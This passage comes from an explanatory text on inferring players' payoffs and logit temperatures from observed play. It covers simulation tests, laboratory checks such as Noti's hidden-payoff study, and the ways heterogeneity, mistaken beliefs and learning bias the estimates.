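The joint method did slightly better than the standard method with the correct temperature, which the paper calls the oracle, because the joint method uses the correct length of θ. Its estimate may point in the wrong direction, but it can't be too long or too short. If sampling error is spread evenly over five dimensions, fixing the length removes one of them and leaves √(4/5), or 89 per cent, of the error. The expected error is then 0.125, very close to the observed 0.124. The advantage would be smaller in a game with more weights.

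### Wrong lengths, missing features and unknown transitions

Virk and colleagues also tested the estimator when the observer is wrong about the length of θ. They used games with 20 actions per player and eight features, with a true length of 5 and a temperature of 2. They gave the estimator lengths from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and the direction of θ̂ remained accurate throughout this range.

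This result was almost inevitable, because the assumed length only rescales the estimates of θ and τ. Over the range of lengths tested, an observer would have inferred temperatures from about 0.2 to about 20. The assumed length therefore affects the estimate of how careful the players are, but not the estimate of the features' relative importance.

In a more demanding test, Virk and colleagues left out one of the five features in the ten-action games. They compared the direction of the four estimated weights with that of the four weights that best fit the true payoff table. They measured the difference as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, and the error in predicted play as a total variation distance. Both errors fell as the sample grew, and they describe the error in predicted play as relatively small.

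Both measures are hard to interpret without a point of comparison. The cosine measure makes small angles look tiny, so two unit vectors that are 0.124 apart differ by only 0.008. For play, predicting that each player chooses all ten actions equally often requires no knowledge of the games, yet it would be off by only about 0.06 per player. A rough calculation suggests that leaving out one feature produces an error of about 0.02 per player that no amount of data would remove.

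The features in this test were also independent random numbers, so the missing one had little systematic connection with the others. Real features are often related. In the warehouse game at τ = 1, the warehouse with more crates is also the one the guard usually watches. If the observer leaves out the feature for being caught, least squares gives a crate a value of 0.81 instead of 1. In the resulting equilibrium, the thief enters warehouse 1 about 53 per cent of the time, when he actually enters it 47 per cent of the time, so the observer is also wrong about which warehouse the thief prefers.

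For Markov games, Virk and colleagues used eight states, five actions per player, six features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1.5. When the estimator knew the transition probabilities, the error slopes were −0.52 for both the weights and the rewards and −0.54 for the temperature. In a separate comparison, the slope for the rewards was −0.50 with known transitions and −0.48 with transitions estimated from the data. The errors were also nearly the same.

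Estimating the transitions probably reduced accuracy so little because the states had such similar values. The value of each state is roughly the average of 25 random payoffs, so values typically differ from their mean by only about 0.2. A mistake about which state comes next therefore has little effect on the inferred reward. The same mistake would matter much more in a game where some states are far better than others. The simulation also drew the same number of moves in every state, whereas real players may rarely visit some states.

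The construction of these games also helped. Virk and colleagues first chose long-run values that were weighted sums of the features, then worked backwards to the rewards that would produce them. This guarantees the method's main assumption, that long-run values are weighted sums of the chosen features, which need not hold in a game that starts from simple rewards. The random features also rule out the problem of the added constant, which may be why the reward errors here kept falling at the theoretical rate while those of Liao and colleagues levelled off.

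### Players who react to the last move

All these simulated players are in exact logit equilibrium with a shared temperature, and each move is an independent draw. Tests on them can expose a mistake in a proof or a program, or an estimator that needs too much data, but can't show whether the method works on players who behave differently.

The assumption of independent draws fails when players learn or react to one another. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* acknowledges this problem in its estimates of λ, which treat each round as an independent draw even though the language models may learn during a game. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) offers an alternative to equilibrium. In one of its models, both players repeatedly give simultaneous logit responses, and the observer fits payoffs to the resulting long-run distribution of play.

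The warehouse game shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each night the thief and the guard each give a logit response to the other's move from the night before, with the original payoffs and τ = 1. In the long run, the thief enters warehouse 1 on 50.4 per cent of nights and the guard watches it on 55.4 per cent, compared with 46.6 and 68.9 per cent in the logit equilibrium.

An observer who assumes equilibrium and puts the long-run frequencies into Xβ = y gets a weight of 0.20 on each crate and −1.33 on being caught, when the true weights are 1 and −1. The thief therefore appears to care far more about being caught than about the crates, and a longer record would make the observer more confident in this error. The wrong weights still predict the overall frequencies exactly, because two weights can fit two equations.

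The order of the moves would reveal the mistake. The thief enters warehouse 1 on 12 per cent of nights after the guard watched it, and on 98 per cent of nights after the guard watched the other warehouse. If the moves were independent draws from an equilibrium, the two percentages would be the same.

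## Tests on people whose payoffs are known

Simulated players follow the model by construction, but people may not. In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter sets the money payoffs, so an analyst can treat one of them as unknown, infer it from play and compare the estimate with the true value.

### Hiding one payoff at a time

Noti ran this check on Selten and Chmura's whole experiment, which includes a game discussed earlier. The experiment covered 12 two-by-two games, each with a single mixed equilibrium, in 108 sessions. In each session, four row players and four column players played one game for 200 rounds. Noti averaged the players' frequencies within each session, hid the game's eight payoffs one at a time, and inferred each from the frequencies and the other seven payoffs.

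The QRE method solves one player's log-ratio equation for the missing payoff, as shown earlier. Noti took λ = 1.05 from an existing fit to the same 12 games rather than estimating it jointly with the payoff. This λ corresponds to a temperature of about 0.95 points, and the games' payoffs lie between 0 and 22 points.

Noti compared this method with five others. The Nash method picks the payoff that would make the player indifferent between the two actions. Three more methods rest on other behavioural equilibria:

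- in action sampling, players best respond to a small sample of their opponents' moves;
- in payoff sampling, they compare small samples of the payoffs from each of their own actions;
- in impulse balance, the pulls towards each action after a disappointing round cancel out on average.

The last method, quantal regret, does not assume equilibrium. For each candidate value of the missing payoff, it calculates the player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by playing the best single action in all rounds. The estimate is a weighted average of the candidates, with less weight on those that imply more regret.

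| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Within 3 points (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantal regret** | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81 |
| **Action sampling** | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85 |
| **Payoff sampling** | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85 |
| **Impulse balance** | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82 |
| **QRE** | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83 |
| **Nash** | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69 |

A random guess between 0 and 22 would fall within 3 points of the truth at most 27 per cent of the time. The QRE method was significantly more accurate than the Nash method. Quantal regret was more accurate than QRE, but the difference was not statistically significant. Noti kept all estimates between 0 and 22, which limits how large the errors can be.

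The QRE estimates were usually close, but some were far off. The game discussed earlier, in which participants played Up 7.9 per cent of the time and Left 69.0 per cent, has examples of both. Applying the two methods to these average frequencies gives:

| Hidden payoff | True value | QRE | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player, Up and Left** | 10 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| **Row player, Up and Right** | 0 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
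| **Row player, Down and Left** | 9 | 8.9 | 5.5 |
| **Row player, Down and Right** | 10 | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| **Column player, Up and Left** | 8 | 16.0 | 6.3 |
| **Column player, Up and Right** | 18 | 10.0 | 19.7 |
| **Column player, Down and Left** | 9 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| **Column player, Down and Right** | 8 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

The two large QRE errors arise because the row player rarely chose Up, the same problem as before. The column player's equation is off by only 0.63 points, but dividing by 0.079, the frequency of Up, turns this into an error of 8.

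Quantal regret avoids such large errors partly because it averages over the whole range of candidates. When play reveals little about a payoff, the average stays near the middle of the range. For the two payoffs that QRE missed by 8 points, quantal regret gives about 10.0 and 13.5, which are off by 2 and 4.5. Its advantage may therefore come as much from this averaging as from its theory of behaviour, and a QRE method that averaged in the same way might do equally well.

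The estimates also depend on the borrowed λ. For the row player's payoff from Up and Left, doubling λ raises the estimate from 10.1 to 11.8, and halving it lowers the estimate to 6.7. Because Noti's λ came from the same 12 games, the test doesn't show how accurate the method would be with a λ from a different experiment.

An observer could instead estimate the temperature from the same game. If only the row player's payoff from Up and Left is missing, τ is the only unknown in the column player's equation. Left was worth 0.131 more than Right on average, and the log odds of Left were 0.80, so τ is 0.16. Using this value in the row player's equation gives 12.9 for the missing payoff, which is almost as inaccurate as the Nash estimate. The method fails here because it assumes that both players have the same temperature. With all the payoffs known, the row player's equation gives a temperature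 of 0.98, six times the column player's.

Noti's test is also much easier than the problem Liao et al. and Virk et al. address, because the observer knows seven payoffs and λ and has to find only one number. Noti points out that nobody had evaluated the 2018 method of Ling et al. on real behavioural data.

### Is the temperature a stable trait?

If people had a characteristic temperature, an observer could measure it in one game and use it to infer payoffs in another. In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey made it possible to compare temperatures across games by converting the payoffs of several experiments into US cents at 1982 prices. Bland and Turocy reproduce McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for Ochs's game, and *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) quotes approximate values for two constant-sum games, from experiments by Barry O'Neill (1987) and by Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel (1992).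 The last two columns of the table below convert λ into a temperature.

| Data | λ | Temperature in cents | Temperature as a share of the payoff range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ochs, periods 1–16** | 1.86 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| **Ochs, periods 17–32** | 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| **Ochs, periods 33–48** | 3.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| **Ochs, periods 49–52** | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| **O'Neill** | 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| **Rapoport and Boebel** | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.35 |

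Even excluding the infinite estimate, the temperature varies thirteenfold in cents and sevenfold as a share of the payoff range. Some of this variation is due to chance. When Turocy simulated 100 samples of 50 plays of Ochs's game at λ = 1.5, the maximum likelihood estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of 0.78. But each of the first three blocks of Ochs's data contains more than a thousand plays, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain why λ doubled between the second block and the third.

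These differences have a large effect on inferred payoffs. In Ochs's game, the row player earned 4 for Up against Left and 1 for Down against Right. In periods 33–48, participants chose Up 61.0 per cent of the time and Left 30.2 per cent. Suppose an observer knows that the smaller prize is 1 and uses the row player's equation to infer the larger one:

| Source of the temperature | λ | Inferred prize (true value 4) |
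|---|---|---|
| **Same periods** | 3.31 | 3.9 |
| **Periods 17–32 of the same game** | 1.57 | 5.7 |
| **O'Neill's game** | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| **Rapoport and Boebel's game** | 0.25 | 23.6 |
| **Nash equilibrium** | ∞ | 2.3 |

The first estimate is accurate, but the observer could not have made it without already knowing the prize, because McKelvey and Palfrey used all the payoffs, including the prize, to fit λ. Using a λ fitted to the same people playing the same game only 16 periods earlier gives an estimate of the prize that is 43 per cent too large.

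### Multiplying the stakes

A more controlled test changes only the size of the payoffs. Quadrupling every payoff at a fixed temperature has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four. In Ochs's game at λ = 1.5, the model predicts that the row player chooses Up 61 per cent of the time and the column player chooses Left 41 per cent of the time. With payoffs four times as large, it predicts 59 and 24 per cent. The Nash equilibrium stays at 50 and 20 per cent.

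In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little support for the prediction that scaling up payoffs changes play. This matters for every method of fixing the scale. Suppose payoffs quadruple and play doesn't change. An observer who assumes the old temperature in cents will infer that the payoffs haven't changed, and so underestimate them by a factor of four. An observer who knows the new length of θ will infer the right payoffs and find that the temperature has quadrupled. An observer who measures temperature as a share of the payoff range will find the same share as before.

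So the share seems to be the better value to reuse when only the stakes differ. It is still a poor estimate for a different game, as the variation from 0.08 to 0.57 in the earlier table suggests.

Another possible reason for the weak effect of stakes is that people do not value money in proportion to its amount. If utility is the square root of money, quadrupling the money only doubles the utility.

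Turocy uses a game from work by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey in which the difference between utility and money matters. One of the row player's actions pays 200 or 160, depending on the opponent's move, and the other pays 370 or 10. Suppose the opponent chooses evenly, the player's utility is the square root of money, and the temperature is a fifth of the utility range. The player then takes the safer action 66 per cent of the time, although the riskier one pays more on average. An observer who assumes that utility equals money and sets the temperature to a fifth of the actual money range would infer a top prize of about 252 instead of 370.

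### When some players are more careful than others

Most experiments pool the choices of many people and fit one λ to them. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, studied how this affects the estimate when people give logit responses with different λs. For symmetric games with two actions, he proved that the fitted λ is below the group's average λ unless everyone has the same λ. The fitted value approaches the average when the two actions have nearly equal payoffs, and falls toward the lowest λ in the group as the payoff gap grows.

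The reason is that careful players soon run out of mistakes to avoid. Once they almost always choose the better action, widening the payoff gap barely changes their behaviour, and the remaining mistakes come from the careless players. Consider again the group in which half the players have a temperature of 0.25 and half have a temperature of 2, so that their values of λ are 4 and 0.5:

| Payoff gap | Fitted λ | Fitted temperature |
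|---|---|---|
| **Near 0** | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| **1** | 1.40 | 0.71 |
| **2** | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| **5** | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| **Very large** | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Golman concludes that ignoring these differences makes people look less rational than they are. This holds if rationality is measured by λ. But the average temperature in this group is 1.125, and the fitted temperature is below that for gaps of up to about 2, so the same players can look more or less careful than average depending on whether the observer averages λ or τ.

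With more than two actions, a single λ usually cannot reproduce the group's play exactly, so Golman fitted one by maximum likelihood in 8,013 simulations. The fitted λ was below the true average in 93 per cent of them and was, on average, 85 per cent of the true value.

A λ fitted to a mixed group in one game can also predict play badly in another. Golman's example is a 1972 experiment in which 214 people played a game where one action always paid 1 more than the other, and 90 per cent chose it. A single λ of 2.2 fits this result, but so does a group in which half the people have a λ of about 461 and always choose the better action in this game, while the other half have a λ of about 1.39 and choose it 80 per cent of the time. If all payoffs were a hundred times smaller, the first half would still choose the better action 99 per cent of the time and the second half would choose almost at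 random, so the group would choose it 75 per cent of the time. Fitting a single λ to this play would give 108 rather than 2.2.

A mixture of players with different values of λ could explain the conflicting estimates of λ in Selten and Chmura's game. Row players faced a payoff gap of 2.41 and behaved as if λ were 1.02, while column players faced a gap of 0.13 and behaved as if λ were 6.1. If half the players in each role had λ = 0.69 and half had λ = 13.7, the model would match both observed frequencies. This fit is not strong evidence for a mixture, because two free values of λ can often fit two frequencies.

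Letting λ differ between players made the model fit McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's data better, but those differences may not fully explain the improvement. According to Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, each player in this version of the model also believes that everyone else shares their λ, so most players have mistaken beliefs about their opponents.

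### Mistaken beliefs

Rogers and colleagues study two ways to let λ vary between players. In the first, everyone knows how λ is distributed in the population, so beliefs about opponents are correct on average. In the second, players can't imagine opponents whose λ is above some limit, and that limit is higher for players with a higher λ. The least sophisticated players then act almost as if their opponents choose at random. In their experiments, they found significant evidence that λ differs between players and, in some games, that players underestimate their opponents. In most of the games, the competing models fitted about equally well.

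Such mistakes carry over into the inferred payoffs. Suppose the thief and the guard in the warehouse game each believe that the other chooses each warehouse with equal probability, and both give a logit response to that belief at τ = 1. Each then expects a payoff 1 higher from choosing warehouse 1, so the thief enters it and the guard watches it with probability 0.731 each.

An observer who assumes QRE will infer a weight of 1 on each crate and 2 on being caught, when the true weight on being caught is −1. The thief keeps entering the warehouse that the guard usually watches, so the observer concludes that the thief enjoys being caught. The observer solves two equations for two weights, which leaves no residual that could reveal the mistake.

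If the observer asks both players for their beliefs and uses those instead, each equation gives the correct weight of 1 on crates. The weight on being caught drops out because each player believes that both choices carry the same chance of a catch, so the observer can't learn from this play how much the thief minds being caught.

Using stated beliefs does not remove all the noise. The expectations people report vary from person to person and contain systematic errors, which can differ between the two roles in the same game. An observer who applies the same correction to both players may therefore correct one player's beliefs but misjudge the other's.

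Mistaken beliefs could also explain the choices of Selten and Chmura's column players. At λ = 1.05, they would have chosen Left 69 per cent of the time if they had expected the row player to choose Up 2.2 per cent of the time, rather than the actual 7.9 per cent. A small misjudgement of how often the row player chooses a rare action is enough to produce the 8-point errors in the inferred payoffs. We can't tell from the frequencies alone whether the players misjudged this or were a mixture of careful and careless players.

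### Play that changes with experience

One original reason for studying QRE was that learning to best respond may be hard or take a lot of experience (Compte, 2023). This suggests that λ should rise as people practise. In Ochs's game, λ fell slightly at first, then rose, and play in the final block was estimated to be a Nash equilibrium.

Changing λ from block to block doesn't fully solve the problem. Using each block's own λ to infer the larger prize in Ochs's game gives estimates of 2.3, 3.3, 3.9 and 2.5. The first estimate is poor because early play was not close to any QRE. At the best-fitting λ, the model predicts that the row player chooses Up 61.5 per cent of the time, but participants did so only 52.7 per cent of the time. The last estimate is poor because participants played Left more often than in the Nash equilibrium that the model selected.

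Averaging over a period of learning can cause errors even if play is in equilibrium at every moment. Suppose the thief and the guard play at a temperature of 10 for the first half of the nights and, with more experience, at 0.1 for the second half. Overall, the thief enters warehouse 1 on 43 per cent of nights and the guard watches it on 60 per cent. Solving the equations with these averages gives weights of 1.7 on each crate and −6.2 on being caught. The observer would infer that the thief minds being caught 3.6 times as much as losing a crate, although the true ratio is 1.

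The observer can detect this by splitting the record into early and late parts. In this example, each half gives the correct ratio of the two weights. Discarding early rounds also helps if play eventually settles, but it leaves fewer observations. In some games, players who learn from past frequencies may keep cycling and never reach an equilibrium.

### Field data

Outside the laboratory, nobody can look up the true payoffs. Noti notes that comparing estimated values with true ones therefore requires experimental data. For instance, an advertiser bidding for space beside search results knows roughly what a click is worth to the business, but the analyst sees only the bids.

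Analysts have estimated advertisers' values from bidding data by assuming that advertisers keep their regret low. Noam Nisan and Noti tested this approach on people in a laboratory auction and found its estimates at least as accurate as those of equilibrium-based methods. However, the improvement was not significant, and the participants only partly behaved as assumed. Quantal regret relaxes the assumption. Noti and Vasilis Syrgkanis later tested it on data from real advertising auctions, where they could compare the methods only by how well each predicted bids.

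Good predictions alone can't identify the payoffs. In periods 33–48 of Ochs's game, a prize of 3.9 with λ = 3.31 and a prize of 5.7 with λ = 1.57 both imply that the row player chooses Up 61 per cent of the time against the observed opponent. Predicting more rounds of the same play would not show which prize is correct.

A change in the opponent's behaviour can help an analyst tell the two pairs of values apart. If the column player started choosing Left half the time, the row player would choose Up 79 per cent of the time under the first pair and 74 per cent under the second. Several hundred further rounds could reveal the difference, provided that the row player noticed the change and kept the same temperature.
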